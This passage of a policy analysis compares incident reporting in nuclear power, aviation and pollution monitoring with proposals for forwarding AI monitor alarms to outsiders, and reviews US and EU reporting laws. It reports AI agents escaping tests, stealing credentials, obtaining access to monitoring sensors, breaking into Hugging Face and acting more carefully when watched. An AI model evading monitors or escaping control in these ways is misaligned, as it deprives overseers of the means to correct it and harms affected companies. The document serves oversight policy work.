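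It is less clear whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude and a fixation on correcting news stories that said the Cruise car had caused the accident. But Cruise paid for the investigation, and the lawyers did not interview the regulators. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, on top of a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA.

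An automatic alert would have had limited value because NHTSA already had the crucial evidence. It received the full video on October 3, about an hour before the report that left out the dragging. City transport, police and fire officials saw the video without technical trouble that afternoon, noticed the dragging and asked about it. Raw evidence can make up for a misleading report, but only if the recipient looks at it closely.

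The car also wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, which is why it tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The short clips it sent in the first few minutes ended before the dragging. A message written by its software would probably have described a minor collision, even if no executive had edited it.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) shows how a habit of not reporting can develop over many years. In July 2000, an employee of a General Electric subsidiary that inspected TEPCO's nuclear plants wrote to Japan's nuclear regulator, alleging that TEPCO had falsified reports about a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. The regulator asked TEPCO to check, and TEPCO could not confirm the problem. The regulator's own inspection that September found nothing. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems cites sources who said TEPCO had destroyed the inspection records and repaired the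 equipment.

The Japan Times (2002) reported that in December 2000 the regulator sent TEPCO documents that included the informant's name, against government policy. The regulator and TEPCO did not announce 29 suspect cases until August 29, 2002, more than two years after his letter. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned.

According to the industry magazine Nuclear Engineering International, GE supplied copies of inspection documents that TEPCO had destroyed a year after the inspections. Forwarding AI alarms outside the company would be useful partly because the operator would no longer hold the only copy.

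TEPCO says in *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants* that its maintenance staff cared most about restarting reactors on schedule and feared that reporting problems would cause delays. The reporting rules were unclear, and the staff were overconfident that they understood nuclear power best. They came to believe that they did not have to report problems that didn't affect safety. They deleted records of problems and repairs so that nobody could question their decision not to report, and later falsified dates to keep the remaining records consistent.

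This makes it hard to separate misjudging a problem from hiding it. The staff may sincerely have thought the cracks were harmless, and the regulator said that the 29 cases posed no direct serious threat to safety. But because the staff believed nothing was wrong, they destroyed the evidence that someone else could have used to check their judgment.

The 2002 disclosure was incomplete as well. Dawn reported that in January 2007 TEPCO admitted to nearly 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *Toward Recovery of the Public's Confidence in Efforts to Assure the Safety* (2007) describes other utilities announcing falsified data and covered-up problems "one after the other" after the regulator ordered them to investigate their past conduct. We know about Cruise and TEPCO because they got caught, so we can't infer from these cases how often companies withhold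 such information.

### Changing what the instrument sees

Even when outsiders take a reading, insiders can change the conditions under which they take it. TEPCO did this during government inspections in 1991 and 1992, although the inspectors were present and their instruments presumably worked. Its staff knew that the containment vessel of a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi, which is supposed to keep radioactive material in, was leaking too much air to pass. TEPCO's *Final report concerning the problem of leak tests on the primary containment* (2002) confirms that workers injected air to lower the measured leak rate. Modern Power Systems reported that the true rate was 2% a day, against a legal maximum of 0.45%, and that the manipulated result was 0.12%.

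Chinese officials also had a cruder way to lower pollution readings. Greenstone and colleagues mention media reports of people spraying water in front of monitors. They suspect that this was less common than misreporting, and their data suggest that tampering did not undo the gains from automation, at least in the first year. After automation, reported PM10 stayed high, agreed better with satellite data than before and did not bunch around official thresholds. Officials who can no longer edit the data might still spray water near a monitor, but that takes more effort and is easier for others to see.

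In Gujarat, even the plants with assigned auditors knew when an auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls or burn less fuel that day. The unannounced back-checks made this riskier.

An AI company could similarly move its riskiest work to systems that the monitor does not cover, or postpone it until an inspector has left. Unlike smoke, the AI system itself might also detect the monitor and act more carefully while the monitor is running.

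### How far this applies to AI alarms

The evidence gives a good reason to stop operators from editing or holding back alarms that already exist. In China and Gujarat, many insiders misreported figures when they could, and reports became more accurate when that got harder. AI companies also have something to lose from bad readings, and it would be surprising if none of them did the same. But we can't use these studies, including the 35% jump in China, to estimate how many alarms AI companies suppress.

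The main difficulty is that an AI monitor's reading is a judgment about behavior, whereas PM10 is a physical quantity that a second instrument can measure. Whether an agent had a good reason to open a file of passwords depends on its instructions, the limits of the task and what counts as a good reason. If AI companies began forwarding all their alarms and the total rose by a third, they might previously have been hiding some. But a new model might also be behaving worse, or an engineer might have made the monitor more sensitive, and there is no independent measurement, like a satellite's, to show which explanation is right.

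Experts may disagree about the same evidence. In a preliminary review of TEPCO's 29 suspect cases, Japan's regulator found no problem with 14 and attributed the allegations to differences in technical opinion between TEPCO and GE. Reviewers of AI alarms should expect many such disputes and should not treat each one as proof that the company lied.

Back-checks could still work, and would in one respect be easier than in Gujarat, where engineers returned to a plant days later, when its emissions might have changed. If the operator keeps complete logs, an independent reviewer can examine exactly what the monitor examined, without knowing its verdict. If the monitor's verdicts regularly favored the company more than the reviewer's did, that would be a warning sign, like the cluster of readings just below the legal limit in Gujarat.

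Random back-checks are much worse at finding alarms that a monitor should have raised but didn't. At plants under Gujarat's old system, over 40% of the back-checked readings broke the legal limits, so even a small sample would have exposed the problem. Serious AI incidents are much rarer, and Anthropic found four in a review of about 481 million transcripts. If each incident had occupied a single transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

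An AI company also usually controls much more of the measurement than a Chinese city did. The central government set the pollution standards, and the definition of PM10 stayed the same when monitoring was automated. An AI company often defines dangerous behavior, trains the monitor to recognize it and decides which systems to watch, so it can lower the number of alarms without hiding any.

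## Automatic alerts to outsiders in nuclear power and aviation

In nuclear power and aviation, people do most of the reporting to the authorities, although those who want AI alarms to go outside the company often cite these industries on the assumption that their machines report trouble automatically. When something goes wrong at a US reactor, someone at the plant telephones the regulator, and the plant's emergency data link sends nothing until staff have declared an emergency and switched it on. Of the best-known systems in the two industries, only the one that tracks airliners in distress both detects a dangerous event and alerts outsiders without anyone's approval, and it sends little more than the aircraft's position.

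### A reactor's data link to its regulator

The Emergency Response Data System (ERDS) connects computers at US nuclear plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a reactor core partly melted. The plant's first call to the NRC's regional office on the morning of the accident reached an answering service. For days afterward, the agency relied on figures read out over the telephone and sometimes misunderstood them. On March 30, NRC officials in Maryland recommended an evacuation partly because they mistook a radiation reading from just above the plant's vent stack for one from outside the site.

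According to *Task III.A.3*, the NRC concluded that its staff needed to analyze plant conditions from directly transmitted information instead of a voice link. The switch took more than a decade. NRC's *Emergency Response Data System (Generic Letter 89-15)* (1989) still describes a voluntary program that would send a "limited set of parameters", and the NRC made participation mandatory only in 1991. People also disagreed about the NRC's proper role in an accident, according to Jolicoeur's (1991) guide to the system. The NRC settled on monitoring and advising, while the plant's operators continue to run the reactor.

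Every nuclear plant has a list of emergency action levels, which are conditions chosen in advance, such as a particular radiation reading inside the reactor building. Each one corresponds to one of four classes of emergency: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. (An "alert" here is a grade of emergency, not a signal from a monitor.) Under Appendix E to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, the staff must be able to assess the condition and declare the right class within 15 minutes of the instruments showing it, then notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. Federal regulations give them up to an hour from the declaration to call the NRC and, for an alert or anything worse, to activate ERDS.

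From then on, the plant's computers send new readings every 15 to 60 seconds, and nobody edits them on the way. The readings cover the reactor core and its coolant, the containment building, radioactive releases and the weather at the site. The NRC sorts and files them for its Operations Center and regional response centers, and the plant's state receives them too. Officials can use the data to check the plant's account of the accident and its advice on protecting the public. State and local authorities decide whether to evacuate.

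The plant's staff can therefore stop the data by not declaring an emergency or by not activating the link. The regulations discourage staff from withholding a declaration mainly through the 15-minute clock for making one, which starts when the indications are available to the operators, even if nobody has interpreted them yet. Appendix E also forbids plants from treating the 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the problem and avoid a declaration. An inspector can later compare the recorded readings with the time of the declaration. AI rules could adopt this clock almost unchanged, which would settle when the period of "a matter of days" begins.

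After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) task force recommended studying whether the Emergency Response Data System (ERDS) should transmit continuously, so that plant staff would not have to activate it in an emergency. Fifteen years later, the rule still requires the plant to activate it. For reactors licensed under the newer Part 53, the rule in the eCFR requires the plant to activate its data links as specified in its emergency plan.

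The requirement may loosen further. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026, would let large reactors choose performance-based emergency planning instead of Appendix E, which contains the technical requirements for ERDS. Its discussion of emergency planning doesn't mention ERDS, so it is unclear what data a plant that switched would have to send. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October. According to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026), a different rule became the first major reactor change that the NRC had finalized under the same executive order at that time.

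If OpenAI had copied ERDS exactly, no outsider would have received anything about the port sweep of June 27, because the responders saw no emergency to declare. But if the company's action levels had included an agent gaining administrator access to a shared server, the staff would have had 15 minutes to declare an emergency on July 5, and an outsider would have been receiving data well before the tests resumed on July 7. The value of a system like ERDS for AI depends heavily on which events the action levels include and who chooses them.

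### Reports that people telephone and write

Most of what the NRC learns about problems at reactors comes through two older reporting requirements, sections 50.72 and 50.73 of its regulations. Both date from 1983, according to the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000).

Section 50.72 requires someone at the plant to phone the NRC's Operations Center on a dedicated line, or on any working phone if that line is down. Besides declared emergencies, the rule covers a list of lesser events with deadlines of one, four or eight hours. For example, the plant has four hours to call if the emergency cooling system discharges water into the reactor because of a genuine signal, and eight if a contaminated worker has to go to an outside hospital. The NRC wants these calls because it may need to act immediately or answer public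 concern with accurate information, but it says the vast majority do not require it to activate its incident response program.

The agency then usually enters the notice in an internal database, emails the relevant staff and posts it on a public website by the next business day, according to *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024). A mistake in the first call is tolerable because a written report comes later. According to the NRC, Section 50.73 gives the plant 60 days from discovering a reportable event to submit that report, which must explain the causes and what the plant is doing about them.

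The telephone rule also applies to lesser events that the plant discovers late, if they happened within the previous three years. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach within hours of discovering it in its old records, but could have sent the full explanation later.

Both requirements produce ordinary filed reports. Plant staff decide whether an event fits the definition and how to describe it. But the NRC has other ways to catch omissions, including resident inspectors who work at each site and can look at the plant's logs. An AI regulator that copied only the telephone call would have to trust the caller much more than the NRC does.

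After four decades, the industry and its regulator still disagree about which events justify an urgent call. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to drop all the nonemergency notices. Companies told the agency that they would lose little, because they learn mainly from the written reports, inspection reports, NRC communications and an industry database (NRC, *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events*, 2021). The NRC's staff agreed in part, and in 2024 they proposed dropping six kinds of notice and keeping five, with revised guidance for two others. They estimated a net benefit that is small for an entire industry, at $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the life of the rule.

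The proposal acknowledges that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later. One staff member formally objected that the work of gathering information would shift to the resident inspectors, which the commissioners had told the staff to avoid. An alternative from within the staff is to keep three of the notices but consider allowing more than eight hours for them. That seems a sensible compromise for AI too, where some alerts could be given more time instead of being dropped. The NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2024 Commission Papers* listed no decision as of June 2026.

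An AI regulator would have good reason to keep an equivalent of one of the six notices, the one covering a major loss of a plant's ability to communicate with the outside or to assess an emergency. A resident inspector may well notice such a failure anyway, but an outsider who receives only alerts from an AI company would not.

The proposal would also let plants send some notices through an online portal instead of by telephone. Someone at the plant would still have to decide to report the event and fill in the form. Much so-called automatic reporting works this way, with a computer delivering a message that a person chose to send.

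### Instruments that the recipient owns

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. At many facilities, the agency has installed its own cameras, electronic seals and radiation detectors. Some of these send data to its headquarters in Vienna or to a regional office, and the facility's staff neither write nor approve the transmissions. Countries that have adopted the Additional Protocol, which widens the agency's access, must allow this unattended transmission, although the arrangements have to take account of commercially sensitive information.

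The IAEA chooses the instruments, authenticates the data and designs the equipment to reveal tampering. AI companies usually control their own monitors. An independent team that ran its own monitor on a company's logs would be in roughly the IAEA's position if the logs were complete.

But the IAEA's equipment is mostly for inspection rather than for raising alarms. A camera takes pictures at intervals or when something in view changes, and a seal records when someone opened it. Analysts then compare the evidence with what the country has declared. The agency aims to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods reflect roughly how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon. They are all much longer than the roughly three days in which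 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and stole from it.

The host country can also end the arrangement. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to recordings from some of its cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of them. The agency could not put them back by force, but it could report Iran to its Board of Governors, which can refer a country to the UN Security Council. Other governments also knew that the agency could no longer monitor part of Iran's nuclear program.

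In March 2022, after Russian forces had seized the Chornobyl site in Ukraine, the IAEA stopped receiving data from its monitoring systems there and announced the loss publicly. It could report the loss because it had been expecting data. ERDS is normally silent, so the NRC can't tell a dead link from a quiet reactor, and Appendix E makes plants test the connection, by default every quarter. A system for forwarding AI alarms would also be silent for long periods. A routine message every few minutes would confirm that the monitor is running and would cost little to add.

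### The "snitch patch"

Aviation's best-known automatic detector caught mistakes by air traffic controllers. Controllers at the Federal Aviation Administration's en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports, generally have to keep planes at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The FAA traditionally called a controller's failure to do this an operational error, and for many years it depended on people to report these errors.

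In the mid-1980s the FAA installed software at these centers so that management would find out when two planes came too close. It compared radar tracks with the separation standard and alerted supervisors to violations. Its formal name was the Operational Error Detection Program, but controllers called it the "snitch patch". They already had a conflict alert on their own screens, which warned them of a possible collision while they could still prevent it.

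Reported errors rose after the automatic alert system was introduced, as one would expect, but the timing makes its effect hard to measure. President Reagan had fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, and the FAA was still rebuilding the workforce, so controllers may also have been making more mistakes.

Facilities without the software provide better evidence. In 2004 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that only the 20 en route centers detected errors automatically, and that airport towers and approach-control facilities relied on self-reporting, which the auditors considered unreliable. The approach-control facility at Dallas–Fort Worth recorded two errors in roughly the first half of that year. After a whistleblower prompted an investigation, managers had to review radar recordings routinely, and the facility recorded about three dozen errors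 in the second half, an increase far too large to be explained by changes in traffic or staff.

The software's records later helped auditors check whether a rise in reported errors was real. *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (Guzzetti, 2012) shows that reported errors rose nationally from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 the next year. The FAA attributed the rise to a new program that encouraged controllers to report voluntarily. But a 2013 audit by the inspector general found that errors had also risen by 39% at the en route centers, where software had been detecting them for years whether or not anyone reported them. The auditors concluded that part of the increase was real.

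This suggests a way to interpret changes in the number of AI alarms. A company could keep one simple monitor unchanged while it improves the others. If the total number of alarms then jumps but the old monitor's count does not, the cause is probably better detection. A jump in both is more worrying. The comparison would become less reliable as new models learned to do things the old monitor wasn't built to recognize, so it might be useful for only a year or so.

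The effect on controllers' behavior is less well documented. Controllers have long said they leave extra space between planes to avoid setting off the software, which probably makes a collision slightly less likely but wastes airspace and causes delays. They had good reason to be cautious. According to *Flying*, the software treated two planes 4.9 miles apart and flying away from each other as a violation, and until 2009 error reports named the controller, whose supervisors automatically removed them from their position. The FAA then ended the automatic removal and, according to AIN's *FAA Changes Controller Error Reporting* (2009), took names out of error reports to encourage people to report problems. The controller's own facility still knew who was involved and could order more training.

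AI developers might respond similarly, by having agents stop well short of anything that could trigger an alarm. That caution would be useful when an agent is working near a password file, but less useful in a test of how dangerous a model is, because a test that avoids every alarm reveals little.

Detection also left managers free to decide how to classify an event. In 2008, the inspector general found that managers at the same Dallas–Fort Worth facility had misclassified 62 events as pilots' mistakes or as no violation, despite having the radar data. The FAA has since given staff outside the facilities a larger role in validating such events.

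The snitch patch automatically reported an air traffic controller's mistake to a supervisor in the same building. It is sometimes cited as a precedent for alerting a regulator because the FAA is one, but the FAA also runs the control centers, so the alert stayed inside the organization whose employee had made the mistake. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be an alarm that bypasses the on-call engineer and alerts a central safety team. That would help when the engineer is tired, but not when an executive doesn't want to tell anyone.

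### Aircraft that report their own distress

On March 8, 2014, Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared from controllers' screens with 239 people on board. The rescue coordination center in Kuala Lumpur did not become active until more than four hours later. During that time the airline told controllers that the plane was in Cambodian airspace, because it was relying on a display of the plane's projected position. An error like this could delay a search even if nobody hid anything.

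The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, responded by requiring autonomous distress tracking on airplanes that have a maximum takeoff weight of more than 27 tonnes and received their first airworthiness certificate in January 2024 or later. When in distress, such a plane must transmit information that reveals its position at least once a minute, without any action by the crew.

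The standard defines distress as a state that can result in an accident if nobody corrects it. Equipment makers turn this definition into measurable conditions, such as an extreme bank angle, a dangerous speed, a collision course with the ground or the loss of thrust from all engines. One common design is a beacon that transmits through Cospas-Sarsat, the international search and rescue satellite network, which passes the aircraft's position to rescue centers. Airlines and air traffic controllers can look up the position in a shared repository. Other designs send the message through a commercial tracking service, and the airline has to make sure rescuers can get it.

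Pilots can start the transmission themselves. If the automatic trigger started it, they cannot simply switch it off, and it ends when the system detects that the flight has returned to normal. A rescue center that receives a signal will normally try to confirm it with the airline and air traffic control, and can start a search while they check.

The aircraft distress alert is fully automatic and external, and its narrow scope makes it easier to accept. The position of a plane that may be about to crash is not a trade secret, the message doesn't accuse anyone, and the recipient has an obvious job to do. Airlines share far more revealing material, such as recorded flight data and pilots' confidential reports, through separate programs with legal protections. The distress rule is still new and covers only newly built aircraft, so there is more to learn from its design than from its record so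 far.

An AI version of these alerts might include only the time, the company, an identifier for the run and the boundary the agent crossed. An outsider could then call the company and ask what was happening, but would not have enough information to judge the answer.

### What AI shares with these industries and what it lacks

AI companies have the technical means to send alerts like these. Their systems already produce logs and their monitors raise alarms, so forwarding a copy is much easier than connecting a 1970s reactor to a government office. But the institutions and knowledge needed to handle the alerts are much weaker in AI than in nuclear power and aviation.

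Nuclear and aviation alarms benefit from limits that everyone can measure, such as five miles between two planes. A monitor's suspicion that an AI agent is behaving deceptively has no agreed unit. Some limits on agents are almost as concrete as physical ones, such as whether an agent in a sealed test environment has reached the open internet or whether an account with administrator rights exists. These make better triggers than general suspicion, but they still need careful definition, as the millions of flags from Anthropic's scan for signs of internet access showed.

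The risk of losing a license is a large part of why people in nuclear power and aviation act on alarms. The NRC licenses both the plant and the people at its controls. A plant that conceals an event risks its license, and a person at the controls who ignores an emergency action level can lose theirs. An engineer who closes an AI alarm has no professional license to lose. Some laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents, but a duty to report is weaker when no one can lose a license for ignoring it.

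The NRC also staffs its headquarters Operations Center day and night. Its regional centers usually have no staff unless an emergency escalates, so the July 2026 proposal would end monthly communication tests with them, according to the NRC. One continuously staffed center is apparently enough for fewer than 100 power reactors. AI has no established equivalent, and Australia's experience with OpenAI's email to a public inbox shows what can happen without one.

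Experience is the hardest thing to copy. The NRC has collected event reports under the present system since 1983, so its staff can argue about which calls to drop knowing roughly how useful each kind has been. The federal definition of an AI control incident dates only from October 2026, so any list of AI action levels written now will contain bad guesses and should be easy to revise. AI systems also change much faster than reactors, so some experience will be out of date by the time anyone analyzes it.

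An AI system might try to interfere with its alarms, which reactors and airplanes do not do. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring sensors. The IAEA is a better model for this problem than the NRC or the FAA because it designs its equipment on the assumption that someone may tamper with it.

The systems differ most in what a person still has to do before an outsider learns anything:

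| System | Trigger | Data | Recipient | Deadline | Who can stop it | Recipient's response | Automatic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERDS | Plant declares an "alert" or worse | Reactor, containment, radiation and weather readings | NRC and affected states | Within 1 hour of declaration | Plant staff, by not declaring or not activating | Monitors, advises and checks the plant's account | Transmission only |
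| Telephone notice (50.72) | Staff judge that an event is reportable | Spoken description | NRC Operations Center | 1, 4 or 8 hours | Plant staff | Records, circulates and usually publishes it; rarely activates emergency response | None |
| Written report (50.73) | Staff judge that an event is reportable | Causes and corrective actions | NRC | 60 days from discovery | Plant staff and managers | Reviews it and looks for wider lessons | None |
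| IAEA remote monitoring | Schedule, movement or a change in a seal or detector | Images, seal records and radiation data | IAEA | Varies; detection goals of 1 month to 1 year | Host country, by cutting the link or removing equipment | Compares data with declarations, inspects and reports to its board | Recording and transmission |
| FAA "snitch patch" | Planes closer than the separation standard | Radar tracks | Supervisors in the same FAA facility | Almost immediate | Managers, by misclassifying the event afterward | Investigates and, before 2009, removed the controller from position | Detection and an internal alert |
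| Distress tracking | Flight condition likely to lead to an accident | Position | Rescue centers, airline and air traffic control | At least once a minute during distress | Crew cannot cancel an automatic activation; equipment can fail | Confirms the emergency and searches | Detection and an external alert |

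## What AI companies must already report, and to whom

AI companies already have to report some events to governments, but none of the main laws in the United States or the European Union makes them forward a monitor's alarm automatically. Instead, someone at the company decides whether an event meets a legal definition and, if it does, the company files a report. Most of the definitions concern deaths, injuries or very large losses. The AI agents that escaped in 2026 stole credentials and code but, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no escape had clearly met the definition in the state laws.

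### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it is stricter for those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. An event counts if:

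- someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and this leads to death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

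Deception is the only item on this list that a monitor could catch before any harm occurs. But an alarm alone would rarely be enough to show that an incident qualifies. If an agent switches off a logging tool, someone still has to decide whether it was deceiving the developer and whether this makes a catastrophe more likely. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, as Kodama and Chen explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for staff at AI companies.

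A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both periods start at discovery, so a company could argue that they had not started while it was still investigating an alarm. A US nuclear plant would find this harder to argue, because its 15-minute period starts when the instruments show the problem.

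The report can be very short. It must include the date of the incident, a plain statement of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, so it has little excuse for waiting until it finishes investigating, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal for these reports, which members of the public can also use. An outside safety team that received an alarm could presumably report it there, but Cal OES is only required to review reports from developers. Large developers also use the portal to send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

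The reports are exempt from California's public records law. After considering trade secrets and security, Cal OES or the attorney general can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That list does not include victims or foreign governments, so a report to California about the Medicare breach would not necessarily have reached Australia any sooner.

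Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymized totals. If the incidents of 2026 did not qualify, the first report may be nearly empty, which would not be evidence that few incidents occurred.

A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. The bigger weakness is that Cal OES has to rely on the developer to recognize an incident. The law's reporting provisions don't give the office a right to search a company's logs for unreported incidents.

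Employees can partly make up for this. Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. California also protects employees more generally if they report what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking by their employer. An engineer who thinks the company hid a critical safety incident could therefore go to the state, but one who has only seen colleagues dismiss a troubling alarm is in a weaker position because dismissing it may be legal.

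This law has two other limits as a basis for an alarm system. First, it requires reports only about models above the computing threshold and encourages them for smaller ones. A small model such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, may well fall below the threshold. Second, the duty to report belongs to the developer, even when another organization is operating the model. When Gemini models broke into three companies during a test that Irregular was running, Google would have had to report it, and only after finding out.

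### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but, according to Fischer and Presta, use essentially California's definition of an incident. Kodama and Chen describe the RAISE Act as otherwise quite similar to SB 53, but with more detailed requirements for the safety frameworks that companies publish.

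When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said the law would create an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. It also said the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A specialized office might follow up on reports better than a disaster agency that handles AI as a minor duty, but it will receive few reports if the definition excludes nearly everything.

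The shorter deadline is still an improvement, because fifteen days is a long time for an AI incident. The Hugging Face intrusion took only about three days.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models from a lower computing threshold, 10^25 operations, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. Article 55 requires their developers to track, document and report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible ways to correct the problem. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

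- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is broader than California's because it does not require a catastrophe or a death. But it still requires harm, and it has no equivalent of California's category for deceptive models.

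The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds specific deadlines. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Meta did not sign, so it has to show the AI Office another adequate way of complying.

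The code allows signatories less delay in reporting than California does. The deadline starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause, corrective measures and any related patterns the company found while monitoring the model.

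Those patterns can include data on near misses. But the company sends them only in a serious incident report, so the AI Office may learn about the warnings only after the harm they could have helped prevent.

The Act protects confidential information in these reports. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations. For the largest companies, this is a far more serious threat than the American penalties. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026.

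| Rule | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient | Who judges it first | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; an appropriate authority for 24-hour notices | Developer | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities | Developer | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
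| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Developer | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type | AI Office | Developer | None of its own |

### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

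California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organization GovAI. It is easy to see why they would exclude the reporting categories that involve injury or catastrophe.

The deception category is more debatable. OpenAI's agents communicated through a forbidden channel and later obtained credentials for the company's monitoring sensors. The exemption for tests might not apply, since ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. But an agent can get past a control without deceiving anyone about it. California would also have had to find that the behavior showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The new laws in New York and Illinois would probably lead to the same answer.

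The definition mattered more than the deadline in this case. If the laws had required OpenAI to report the compromised server that its responders found on July 5, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, leaving an official about three days to read the report and call OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11. The EU code's five-day deadline would have fallen on July 10, and California's 15-day deadline on July 20, a week after the break-in ended. A report can arrive in time to prevent harm only if the law covers events inside the company's own systems and sets a deadline of a few days at most.

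OpenAI notified the EU of the breach. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all, because the meaning of "serious incident" is disputed. Nobody died or was injured, no critical infrastructure failed, and the breach arguably did not violate fundamental rights or seriously harm property, so OpenAI's report may have been voluntary.

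The opposing argument is that OpenAI should have sent its first report under the code of practice by about July 25. The European Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and the code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

The narrower reading seems closer to the Act's text. The Commission's guidance is not binding, and a voluntary code cannot add a new type of harm to a legal definition. Someone could still argue that stealing credentials and four private code repositories was serious harm to property, or that the theft indirectly led to a violation of privacy rights. Either argument would require evidence of what the stolen files contained.

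OpenAI might also be able to argue that the rules don't cover the model responsible. Kodama and Chen quote the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A research model carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. If the exclusion applies, the rules could miss many of the incidents that happen in testing, where safeguards are often weakest. The wording allows this reading, although it would be odd for a law about dangerous models to treat the same break-in differently depending on whether the model was already on the market.

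If the AI Office uses the investigation to establish that a break-in by an AI agent is a serious incident, companies that signed the code will have five days to report the next one. Otherwise, the AI Office will mostly depend on companies to volunteer information about events like those of 2026. Other companies might also report less after seeing OpenAI notify the AI Office, perhaps voluntarily, and then face an investigation.

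### Federal law and the Super Intelligence Force

No federal law clearly requires AI companies to report escapes. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists more general laws that could apply to some escapes. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some federal laws do the same for industries such as healthcare and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products.

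These laws apply only if there are consequences such as lost data or misled investors. If an agent evades a company's controls in a test without such consequences, the company may have no clear duty to tell anyone. An alarm about an agent opening a file of passwords would not trigger these laws unless someone's data had leaked or the company had misled someone about the risk.

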